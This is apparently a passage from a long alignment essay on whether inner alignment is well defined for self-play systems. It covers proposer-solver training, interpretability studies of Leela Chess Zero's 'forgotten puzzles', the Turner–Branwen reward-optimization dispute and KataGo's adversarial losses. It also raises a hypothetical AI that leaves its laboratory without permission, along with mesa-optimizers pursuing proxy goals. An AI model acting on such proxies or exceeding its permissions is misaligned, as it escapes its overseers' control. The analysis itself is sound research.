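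Their evidence is empirical, not a guarantee about equilibrium. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on outside tests of programming and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the previous best comparable model, even though the models it was compared with had trained on thousands of human-selected problems.

The proposer's reward can also become uninformative. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that some learning rules quickly make a solver's answers nearly deterministic, so it solves each problem either always or never. Under the reward in Absolute Zero, a proposer would then receive 0 for almost every problem. With a different learning rule, the solver's answers stayed varied, and the proposer's objective was easier to learn.

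*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) proves that an update that improves the proposer on its current objective can make it worse on the next one. In the paper's model, a solver of ability a answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), and the proposer aims for a success rate of 50%. Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the question's difficulty is 0.5. The success rate is about 38%, so the proposer lowers the difficulty to 0.4. Meanwhile, the solver's ability rises to 1. Its success rate is now 65% on the new question, which is further from the target than the 62% it would have had on the old one. The theorem covers a single step, so it shows that the proposer can lag behind the solver but not that training must fail.

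Fan and colleagues also reproduced R-Zero, a system in which a question-setter and a solver take turns learning. They found that the difficulty of the questions went up and down instead of rising steadily. The fourth question-setter's questions were easier than the third's for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. To fix this, they first train the question-setter to match a stated level of difficulty, measured by a frozen solver. This gives the question-setter a fixed base objective. The new method raised average scores by 10.9 points over the untrained models and beat R-Zero and Absolute Zero. It also improved the answers the solver learned from, so the fixed target may not account for all of the gain.

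A fixed way of checking answers may not be enough to keep such a system stable. Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) repeated this kind of training with and without a *gate*, a filter that admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. They also repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid program has exactly one possible output. The table gives the solver's accuracy. The proposer's reward was based on true outputs in the "correct output" rows and on its own claimed outputs in the others.

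| Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Correct output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement with itself | On | 67% | 60% |
| Correct output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Agreement with itself | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Without the gate, the Python training pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, and even a reward for the correct output became uninformative. The tiny language has no such programs, and the same reward did little harm there. Without the gate, rewarding agreement led to collapse in both languages, because the solver could earn the full reward by always giving the same wrong answer. With the gate on, this reward worked almost as well as the true one. The reward formula was the same in both cases, so what training selects for depends on which tasks enter the pool as well as on the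 formula.

Some forms of language-model self-play have a fixed target. In SPIN, the target is a set of human examples, and a model trains against its own previous version to produce text more like them. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, SPIN provably converges to the distribution of those examples. But *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), which analyses and extends this family of methods, proves convergence only for the average of all the models produced in training, whereas developers use the last one.

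Developers can also train a model on exploitability directly. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that reads a table of payoffs and proposes a strategy for each player. Competitive self-play, with opposite rewards for the two sides, failed. Training was stable when the developers instead rewarded the model for proposing strategies that an opponent could not exploit. This objective stays fixed throughout training, and it was practical here because the best response to a strategy is easy to compute for a small table of payoffs.

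## What do networks trained by self-play compute, and by what standard could it be misaligned?

We can't tell how a trained network arrives at its answers just by knowing a fixed objective, even one that training reaches. Inner alignment depends on how the network arrives at them, because a mesa-objective is inside the model. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design, has one of the best-studied networks trained on self-play games.

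Leela's network has two main outputs. The *policy head* gives every legal move a probability, and the *value head* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Normally a tree search uses both, but the network can also play alone by choosing the move with the highest probability. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network has a Lichess rating of over 2600 when it plays this way. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a plain network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like tree search by itself, so Leela's network is a natural place to look for a mesa-optimizer.

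### Signs of look-ahead

The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of internal values, or *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can study what it computes about a particular square. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network does not. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about the square where the third move lands should affect its choice of first move.

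Their first test was *activation patching*. They changed each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the original solution looked worse. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square with those from the changed version. In layer 10, patching the third move's square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no special role in the puzzle, the most sensitive gave an average reduction of only 0.55.

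The second test concerned attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues set this single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's 4,095 other connections together had a much smaller effect. For the third test, they trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's activations. It predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

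These results are good evidence that the network uses information about its own future moves, at least in hard tactical positions. They do not show that it searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the line the network ended up playing and did not test whether it compares several. To be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, it would have to compare a range of options and pick the best.

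Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to later moves and alternative lines. Probes could still read some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy. To test whether the network compares alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two lines of roughly equal merit, where the network gave each line a probability of about one half. Disrupting the first move's square in one line made the network favour the other line. Disrupting the *third* move's square often did so as well, which suggests that the network takes into account where each alternative leads. Cruz adds that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

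Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they broke the network's computation into thousands of simpler features and traced which ones contributed to each candidate move. The features behind different moves formed largely separate, parallel pathways. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, but gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that did not end the game. Lin and colleagues attribute the checkmate's lower probability to features that put too much weight on defence.

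### Forgotten puzzles

Lin and colleagues' example is a single position, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They used a version of the *logit lens*, which switches off everything the later layers would add and reads off the move the network would choose at that point. Applying it to each of the 15 layers yields a series of players that mostly get stronger with depth. In many puzzles, however, the winning move was ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*.

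The study collected 8,648 of these cases in which the full network also gave each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50%, once the correct first move had been made. The network could therefore finish the winning line if it played the first move. In 45.6% of the cases, the line ended in checkmate.

The three tests for look-ahead gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles, though the effects were somewhat weaker on forgotten ones. The probe was 79% accurate on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the middle layers had found the right move only by chance or by a crude rule of thumb. They used 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they cut the connection from the third move's square to the first's, the correct move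 lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. So look-ahead was necessary for the solution in at least some of these puzzles. The true share may be higher, because the information could also travel by other routes.

What replaces the winning move is usually something quiet. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice and about three quarters begin with a check, but in 68.3% of the puzzles the network chose a move that was neither forcing nor a capture. To measure this tendency, Sandmann and colleagues used hand-written evaluation terms from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, such as the safety of the king and the threats each side makes. Early and middle layers favoured moves that attacked the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety. ("Safety" here has only its chess meaning.)

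This could have been a side effect of some other change, so Sandmann and colleagues intervened on the network's activations. They found the direction that made the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at the second-to-last layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose the direction or strength of the push. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Pushing in random directions helped much less. The intervention shows that a learned preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but they do not know in detail how the network implements it.

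### Three standards for the same move

Passing up a forced checkmate seems an obvious mistake for a chess network, but we can call it misalignment only if we know which objective the network has departed from. There are at least three candidates: the target that the policy head learns to match, the network's own estimate of the position, and the result of the game.

The policy head does not learn directly from wins and losses. As in AlphaZero, it learns to match the outcome of a search, specifically the share of *visits* that the search gives to each move. Sandmann and colleagues describe how Leela's search distributes them. At each step, it follows the move with the highest value of

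Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimated result after the move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability from the policy head, n is the number of visits the move has received, and N is the total for all moves. The constant c sets how much the second term matters. (In Leela it grows slowly with the number of visits.)

Suppose there are only two moves, and c is 2. A quiet move has a P of 0.8 and leads to an even position, so its Q is 0. A sacrifice has a P of 0.2, but the value head values the resulting position at 0.6. If an unvisited move has a Q of 0, the search visits the quiet move first. After four visits, the quiet move scores 0.64 and the sacrifice 0.8, so the search visits the sacrifice, and its Q rises to 0.6. By the 800th visit, about nine in ten visits have gone to the sacrifice, and the policy head is trained to match that share.

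Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. It gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and more visits than any other move in 99.4% of the puzzles. They conclude that the network is at fault, not its objective. The positions had most likely never occurred in training, but training on them would have pushed the network towards the solution.

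This target changes as the player improves, because the network supplies both P and Q. If an earlier version of the network could not yet evaluate the attack and valued the position after the sacrifice at −0.3, the quiet move in the two-move example would get about 96% of the 800 visits. Playing the quiet move would therefore match the earlier network's training target, although it departs from the later network's target.

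Jenner and colleagues report that the network in these studies learned by supervised learning from an earlier model's searches, instead of generating its own games as it trained. It therefore had a fixed base objective during training, which was to predict the earlier model's search results and game outcomes. But for positions missing from the training data, that objective is defined only if we specify which network would guide the search. Sandmann and colleagues used the finished network, but the earlier model might have given some puzzles a different target.

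The second standard is the value head's estimate. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the position after the correct move a higher chance of winning than the position after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues obtained these estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again on the new position. In the original position, where the network has to choose, the value head's output did not indicate a win, so the 97.0% figure doesn't show that the network acted against an estimate it had when choosing.

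| Average or median for each set of puzzles | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of search visits on the correct move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Policy probability of the correct move (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| The same at the second-to-last layer (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Estimated chance of winning before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Estimated chance of winning after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |
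| Policy loss at the final layer | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| Policy loss at the second-to-last layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |

As in AlphaZero, the value head's estimate depends on how well the network itself plays. Sandmann and colleagues checked its consistency by averaging the estimates for the positions after each possible move, weighted by the probability the network gives that move. For forgotten puzzles this gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The correct move has an average probability of only 16.9% but accounts for more than half of that chance. If the network played it 90% of the time and nothing else changed, the same calculation would give roughly 69% for the same position.

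Only the third standard stays fixed during training. The result of an actual game depends on the opponent, but a forced checkmate works against every opponent, so when a puzzle has one, the rules of chess determine that the solution wins. In other puzzles the solution wins material or a decisive advantage, and we have to rely on a strong program's analysis, but the answer still does not depend on Leela's progress. In 49 of the forgotten puzzles, the search's most visited move was not the correct one. Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49, so if the network had matched its training target there, it would still have played a worse move.

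### From single moves to a whole network

Best play in one position scores only a move, so to get a base objective that scores a whole network, we have to choose which positions count and how much. That choice can determine whether the final layer seems to make the network better or worse. When its moves are read from the second-to-last layer, the network plays the correct first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, all of which the full network gets wrong. But in a tournament between the layers, the full network had an Elo rating of 2268, and the second-to-last layer had a rating of 1670.

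The last layer also has mixed effects on the policy loss, which measures the policy's mismatch with the search's visits. It increases the loss on forgotten puzzles and reduces it on solved ones. Averaged over all the puzzles in both sets, the loss is about 0.98 for the full network and 1.21 without the last layer. Because training minimizes average loss, it favors keeping a layer that worsens the policy on some winning sacrifices if the layer improves it enough on other positions.

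Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested how far puzzle skill and playing strength can diverge. They argue that search results are a poor target for a network that will play without search, because visit counts are only a noisy guide to the best move and a network without search reaches different positions from the ones it learned on. They therefore trained a newer Leela network further by having it play itself without search, rewarding it for its game results and penalizing it for dropping moves that the original network had considered promising. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A comparison network trained only on puzzles improved most on them but lost about 260 Elo points.

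A developer who calls a network misaligned because it misses sacrifices, and then corrects it using only puzzles, may end up with a weaker player. Puzzles are an unusual selection of positions. Each has a clear winning move, which is often the kind of risky move that loses in ordinary games.

### A preference or a mistake?

Forgotten puzzles resemble goal misgeneralization. Safe play usually helps the network win, so it could serve as a proxy for winning, much as going right did for reaching the coin in CoinRun. In forgotten puzzles, safe play conflicts with winning, and the network plays safe even though it can still carry out the winning line. Sandmann and colleagues similarly describe the preference for safe play as sensible for the training positions but carried over to positions where it conflicts with the solution.

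On the other hand, the network may be wrong about which move wins. A strong human player who declines a sound sacrifice usually wants to win but has misjudged the risk. A rule such as "sacrifices rarely work" is a belief about chess, and by Langosco and colleagues' distinction an error in it would be a failure of capability.

The value head gave the network only a 21.6% chance of winning in forgotten puzzles, but this estimate doesn't show whether the network failed to find the win or found it and played safe instead. The value head predicts the results of the network's own style of play, so an accurate one would give a low chance of winning in either case.

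Steering does not distinguish a competing goal from an exaggerated estimate of danger either. Pushing the activations away from safety could weaken the goal or correct the estimate, and the network would play more sacrifices in both cases. As with KataGo, a more informative experiment would correct only the network's internal assessment of the winning line, if it has one. If the network still played safe, that would be evidence for a competing goal.

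A mesa-optimizer must represent an objective and use it to rank its options, and nobody has located where the network does this. The experiments have found representations of future moves, connections that carry information between them, and signs that the network weighs alternatives. Lin and colleagues also found features that become active when the network's estimate for the current position is very high or very low. These features describe the position as a whole, so they do not show that the network scores each line of play and picks the best. The network may instead have learned many rules linking patterns of future moves to good first moves, in which case it could pass every look-ahead test so far without having a mesa-objective.

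### Does AlphaZero optimize its reward?

With search added, Leela solves most of the forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the complete engine with different limits on the number of positions it could examine, and also ran a version that took its policy from the second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of forgotten puzzles in which each configuration played the correct first move.

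| Limit on positions examined | Full network | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The network and the engine built around it can therefore appear to pursue different things. This difference is central to a dispute between Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, who disagree about whether systems like AlphaZero optimize their reward. The dispute arose in the discussion of Turner's 2024 post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, in which he claims that nobody has used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward.

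*Reward is not the optimization target*, an earlier post by Turner, defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the post's analysis to *model-free* methods, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour after rewards without using a model of its environment to plan ahead. AlphaZero does plan ahead, so Branwen treated it as a glaring exception. Turner replied that the lesson still applies, because AlphaZero's search mostly relies on a learned estimate of how good each position is, and training on a reward does not guarantee that the estimate tracks that reward. It might instead track something that coincided with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. Turner accepts that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search over actual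 rewards, but points out that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its search.

Branwen answers that the search corrects such errors. As the tree grows, more of its branches reach the end of the game, where the rules give the true result. With enough search, errors in the learned estimates stop affecting the system's choice of moves, and it will give up pieces or anything else whenever that leads to a win. On this view, the network is a cache of approximate answers that saves the search from working everything out afresh. Branwen also points to early Go programs that used this kind of search. When they were ahead, they gave away territory to make victory more certain, because their reward counted only wins, not the margin.

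Turner has the better case about the bare network, which plays well without any search but repeatedly passes up wins that the search would find. No one has yet found a representation of the reward inside it. The table supports Branwen about the engine, because a modest amount of search reverses nearly all of these choices. But it also shows how much the engine depends on learned estimates. Few searches of this size reach the end of every line, and Sandmann and colleagues note that the search finds the solution only because the value head correctly judges the position after the first move. When the value head misjudges that position, the search can abandon the winning branch.

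Branwen's argument about unlimited search is correct, but it would also hold if the network's estimates were random, so we can't use it to infer what the network has learned. Actual searches stop far short of the limit, as KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack show. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) examines the gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, which are simple enough to check a program's moves against perfect ones.

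The engine as a whole is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because programmers wrote its search. Training, however, produced most of the estimate that the search relies on. This mixture makes alignment easier to study, because the objective is a number that we can read off for any position. In an endgame with few enough pieces to solve completely, we could compare that number with the true result.

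The dispute also leaves open which reward the system would be optimizing. A search that reached the end of every line would find the best play against a perfect opponent, because it scores each move by the opponent's best reply. This is the fixed standard behind exploitability, and it has the same drawback against weaker opponents. In a position that is lost against perfect play, an unlimited search scores every move −1, so its scores don't favor a move that sets a trap, even if nine out of ten opponents would fall into it.

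## Can inner alignment be defined without a base objective?

Researchers have proposed several ways to revise or replace the definition of inner alignment. They wrote most of them with ordinary training in mind, but we can apply each one to two self-play cases. One is the rock-paper-scissors player that chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, a case simple enough to calculate every score. The other is KataGo, which plays Go better than any human but loses large rings of stones to weak adversaries.

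### Fixing a moment or an equilibrium

The most conservative option is to keep the original definition but define a player's base objective separately at each time t, as its expected game reward against the opponents it faces then. If the 60/20/20 player trains against a copy of itself, it earns 0 per game, which is 0.4 less than it would earn by always playing paper. Suppose the copy later plays paper 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. Always playing scissors would now earn 0.4, while the 60/20/20 player earns −0.16, so it falls 0.56 short even though it hasn't changed.

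The definition applies at a particular time, so its result can be expected to change during training. A more serious problem is that it can miss a proxy. Suppose two mesa-optimizers face the 60/20/20 opponent. One has the objective of winning and an accurate model of how its opponent plays, while the other has the objective of playing paper. Both will always play paper as long as the opponent stays fixed, so both are perfectly aligned at time t. Only changing the opponent would reveal the difference, but that would also change the base objective.

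A similar difficulty came up in a discussion of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word of a text. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective* considers several answers, including "predict the next word", "predict the next word of typical 2019 internet text" and "predict the next word of a text drawn from the training data". The last is closest to what OpenAI did. But it gives no score for prompts outside the training data, so a model could never do badly by it in a new situation, and pseudo-alignment would be impossible by definition. One commenter accepts this consequence, arguing that we can ask what training signal GPT-3 would have received on data it never trained on, but not what signal it did receive.

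For self-play, we can answer part of this hypothetical question by freezing the opponent from time t, starting a game from any position and scoring the result, even if training never reached that position. A base objective dated to time t therefore covers new positions but not new opponents. We could use it to show that KataGo mishandles a ring of stones against a copy of itself, but not to judge the games KataGo lost to the adversary.

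We could choose an equilibrium instead of a date, and score a player by its results against an equilibrium opponent. In rock-paper-scissors that opponent plays each move equally often, and every strategy earns 0 against it. The 60/20/20 player would then count as perfectly aligned, as would a player that always chooses rock. If we use exploitability instead, the 60/20/20 player falls 0.4 short. Equilibrium works better as a standard in Go, because every position has a definite result under best play. By this standard KataGo makes a mistake when it abandons a ring in a winning position, whoever its opponent is. But a mistake does not show that it has the wrong objective. Training may also stop short of an equilibrium, as it did for the language models of Liu and colleagues.

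We could keep the definition by accepting that the base objective is ambiguous and calling a system misaligned only if it fails under every reasonable reading. A Go program that tried to lose would count as misaligned. The 60/20/20 player would not, because it does as well as possible against an equilibrium opponent. KataGo would not either, if "beat players like yourself" is a reasonable reading of its objective. This definition lets us use the term without settling which reading is right, but it leaves out the cases specific to self-play.

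### Functions of different things

Another objection applies even when training has a fixed objective. A base objective scores whole models, whereas a mesa-objective scores the options a model considers, such as moves or plans. Two functions with different inputs cannot be equal, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to agree. If they cannot agree, perfect inner alignment is impossible in principle.

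We can compare a mesa-objective with a base objective by translating one function into the other. If one robot wants to turn the world into paperclips and another into staples, their goals conflict even though they choose among different actions, because both goals concern the same world. Similarly, we can find the policy that is best by a given mesa-objective and score it by the base objective. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* treats both objectives as functions from a network's parameters to a number, with all the training data built into the base objective. It also suggests that both functions might have to give equal scores to models that behave alike.

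In rock-paper-scissors the translation is easy. If a mesa-objective assigns values to the three moves, a strategy's value is the average of these, weighted by how often it plays each move. For a strategy that plays the moves with probabilities r, p and s, the base objective against the 60/20/20 opponent is

0.4p − 0.4s

A mesa-objective agrees exactly with this base objective if it values rock at 0, paper at 0.4 and scissors at −0.4. When the opponent's mix changes to 20/60/20, the base objective becomes 0.4s − 0.4r, and the same mesa-objective no longer agrees with it. In EleutherAI's formulation, building in the training data also builds in the opponent. Translation therefore removes the problem of different inputs, but the base objective still changes as the opponent learns.

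The objection also suggests comparing the mesa-objective with the game reward instead of the base objective. A mesa-objective such as "win this game" scores outcomes, as does the game reward, which never changes. If KataGo's network has an objective and that objective is to win, it matches the game reward, and the lost rings are errors of judgement. If its objective is to reach positions from which it would beat a copy of itself, the two differ. The 60/20/20 player is only a set of three probabilities, so it has no internal objective to compare. However, the game reward alone does not determine which player training favours. A mismatch would therefore show that the player has an objective other than winning, but not that it failed to learn what training selected for.

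### What the designers intended

Hubinger reorganized the vocabulary in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). In this scheme, a system is *impact aligned* if it does nothing that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It is *intent aligned* if the best policy for its behavioural objective would be impact aligned, and *capability robust* if it performs well by its behavioural objective even in new situations. A system that is both intent aligned and capability robust is also impact aligned.

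None of these three definitions mentions a base objective. The base objective enters one level down, where intent alignment follows from outer alignment together with *objective robustness*, which is agreement between the behavioural objective and the base objective. Inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness. The implications are one-way, so a system can be intent aligned without being inner aligned. We can therefore ask whether KataGo is intent aligned without deciding what its base objective was. In the discussion of the post, Hubinger concedes that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment then starts to break down as a concept.

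Hubinger later proposed a broader framework called *training stories*. A training story consists of a training goal, which describes what kind of algorithm the developers want the model to run, and a training rationale, which explains why training should produce that model and not another. In a remark that Turner quotes in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Hubinger says the biggest mistake in the older terminology was assuming that developers should build an aligned model by finding an aligned loss function and then aiming for a model that optimizes it. In a training story, the goal can be a model that does something other than optimize the loss function. The reply about GPT-3 in *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective* likewise recommends asking for the model's training story instead of its base objective.

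This suits self-play well. A developer might want a Go player that works out which move wins against the best replies, although no step of training rewards exactly that. KataGo falls short of this goal. The rationale for its training went wrong in relying on copies to punish each other's mistakes, since copies with the same blind spot may fail to do so. Whether the 60/20/20 player meets the goal depends on what the developer wanted. It misses by 0.4 if they wanted an unexploitable player, but it may be exactly right if they wanted a practice partner with an obvious habit for beginners to discover.

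Critics worry that this freedom makes it too easy for developers to reassure themselves. Others can point out how a written loss function differs from what people value, but if the standard is what the developers meant, the developers can always say that the system meets it. Supporters reply that developers already tell themselves such stories, and that writing them out makes the gaps easier to see. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* supports this reply. It found that OpenAI's plan for an AI research assistant described how the assistant should behave but not what kind of algorithm it should run. The framework can thus show that a goal is vague, but it can't make the goal precise, and perhaps nobody knows how to write a precise goal for a neural network.

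### Behaviour alone

The behavioural objective seems to avoid these problems, because we can infer it without asking what training rewarded, even for a system that has no mesa-objective. Hubinger's definition assumes a perfect method of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring rewards from behaviour. But a critic in the discussion of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* points out that it is far from clear what a perfect method would be.

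If the method assumes that a player always chooses a move with the highest value, the 60/20/20 player must value all three moves equally, because it uses all of them. Other methods assume that players choose better moves more often but not always. In a common version, the probability of a move is proportional to e^u, where u is the move's value, so the value of rock must exceed the others by ln 3, or about 1.1. The same behaviour can therefore imply indifference or a preference for rock, depending on the assumption. The player's beliefs add to the ambiguity. If it thinks its opponent chooses at random, it has no reason to prefer any move, whether it wants to win or lose. Watching more games would not help, because they would only confirm the 60/20/20 pattern.

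If we infer KataGo's objective from its play and assume it makes no mistakes, we have to conclude that the objective does not penalise losing its rings. If we allow for mistakes, we can conclude instead that its objective is to win and that it misjudges the position. Hubinger tries to set mistakes aside by considering the best policy for the behavioural objective, which would make none. If that objective is to win, KataGo is intent aligned but not capability robust. But to infer that objective, we first had to decide that the losses were mistakes.

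The line between goals and mistakes may also be blurred in general. The same critic imagines a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI, and asks in what sense this researcher lacks capability robustness. The reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, which summarized research in the field, also expects no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* considers defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective instead of the behavioural objective. This would settle whether KataGo's goal is to win, if anyone could find a mesa-objective in its network. But the definition would give us nothing to examine in a system without a mesa-objective, and the behavioural objective was attractive because it covers such systems.

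### Reward as a chisel

Turner recommends dropping the division between inner and outer alignment. Turner describes the approach behind it as writing an objective that captures what we want, training the model on it, and getting the model to care only about that objective. Turner argues that a model that searches for high scores will look for errors in the scoring, so the objective would have to be right about every plan the model could think of. Turner also argues that caring about the score is the wrong motivation. An AI meant to make diamonds should care about diamonds, not about how highly some procedure rates its plans for making them.

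Turner instead compares a loss function to a chisel. The loss function shapes the computations inside a network, but it need not resemble the intended result, just as a chisel need not look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws for their own sake. Human values are Turner's main example of learned values that differ from the reward behind them. A soldier who dives on a grenade to save friends is not trying to activate the brain's reward system, even though that system helped form the soldier's values. On this view, the only human-compatible values we know of came from inner alignment failures. Turner counts this as fairly weak evidence against the inner–outer approach, about enough to double the odds against it.

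When rewards change, Turner advises asking what the sequence of rewards does to the network, rather than whether the reward function is "stationary", meaning unchanging. This advice applies directly to self-play. Each update uses the rewards that actually occurred, so it does not matter whether one function describes the whole sequence. Turner also questions Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, which refers to training on unlimited data, because a policy influences which data it gets. For example, someone who avoids dentists never learns what a visit is like. In self-play, the policy also influences the opponent's training.

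When the 60/20/20 player faces a copy of itself, training moves it from scissors towards paper. We can predict this step with Turner's approach, but we can't use it to tell whether the player is misaligned. David Wu's theory is that KataGo's network miscounts the liberties of rings because of the positions it was trained on, so changing those positions might fix the mistake. This is the kind of explanation Turner asks for.

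Turner quotes Shah, who compares "training maximizes reward" to Newtonian mechanics and the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. The simpler description is particularly poor for self-play in a symmetric game, where a player's average reward against its copy stays at zero however much it improves. Turner still accepts it for chess, because both sides see the whole board and the rules determine who won, so he thinks developers need only reward winning. The same reasoning should apply to Go, but KataGo's losses suggest that it is incomplete, because developers also have to decide which opponents the program must beat.

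*Multi-agent safety* reaches a similar view with a different argument. When agents learn among other agents, desirable and undesirable behaviour may not be well defined in the training environment. The paper therefore recommends choosing objective functions based on the motivations they produce, especially a motivation to obey humans.

Turner also warns that adversarial training could have hidden harms. Suppose an AI cares about people, and an adversary looks for situations in which it would leave its laboratory without permission. The adversary makes the AI believe that someone outside will die unless it leaves at once. If developers penalize the AI for leaving, they may weaken its concern for people as well as its tendency to leave without permission. Turner offers this as an intuition about the downsides of extreme robustness, not as a reason to avoid adversarial training.

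One reader agreed that loss functions shape circuits but drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if the loss does not determine what a model will value, developers have even less control than they thought and alignment becomes harder. Turner does not expect a precise theory of how training shapes values to arrive in time, but argues that even rough attempts to understand the process will be useful. In rock-paper-scissors, we can calculate every update in advance. Wu explained KataGo's weakness only after people had found it, so we don't yet know whether the approach can predict such failures in large networks.

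### Progress that carries over

Alignment can also be a matter of degree. A proposal based on gradient descent measures how far progress on one objective brings progress on another. Gradient descent stops when the loss is flat in every direction, whether it has found the best solution or only a local dip. In effect, it tries to make the gradients small. Let L(t) be the loss after t steps of training and G(t) the total size of the gradients. The alignment between what the developer wants and what gradient descent pursues is then

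α = lim_{T→∞} [Σ_{t=1}^{T} (L(t) − L(0))] / [Σ_{t=1}^{T} (G(t) − G(0))]

Suppose two training runs both start with a loss of 5 and a gradient size of 10, and both end with a gradient size of 0. If the first ends with a loss of 1 and the second with a loss of 3, their alignment scores are 0.4 and 0.2. Judged by gradient size, gradient descent did equally well in both runs, but the first run reduced the loss, which is what the developer cares about, by twice as much.

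This measure treats the developer as the base optimizer and gradient descent as the mesa-optimizer. When a reader suggested a similar hierarchy in the discussion of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger called it valid but not helpful, because gradient descent is not an agent and does not try to do anything. We can avoid this dispute by using the ratio for any two quantities that change during training. The proposal also assumes a fixed training setup, including a fixed dataset, which is a bigger problem for self-play.

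If the 60/20/20 player trains against a copy of itself, its loss against that copy is always 0, so we need another measure of what the developer wants. Exploitability is a natural choice. Under the replicator equation, it oscillates forever between about 0.20 and 0.42, with a long-run average of about 0.34. A player that starts at 60/20/20, where exploitability is 0.4, seems to improve by 0.06 in the long run. A player that starts at the point on the same loop where exploitability is lowest seems to get worse by 0.14. The numerator of the ratio has opposite signs for the two players, even though both cycle through the same strategies.

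The proposal also allows a version that covers only the next few steps, which works better. In the earlier example of a self-play step, the player gained 0.04 against its old self while its exploitability rose by 0.05, so each unit of progress on the current objective raised exploitability by 1.25 units. When the player trained against its best-responding opponent instead, it gained 0.1 against that opponent and its exploitability fell by 0.1, so each unit of progress lowered exploitability by one unit. This measure needs a standard such as exploitability, but training does not have to optimize it.

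KataGo's alignment can't be given as a single number, because the result depends on which opponents the developer cares about. Progress in self-play carried over very well to games against human professionals but poorly to games against the cyclic adversary. Training on hand-written positions succeeded completely against the original adversary but nearly failed against the retrained one.

### Ruling out harmful optimizers

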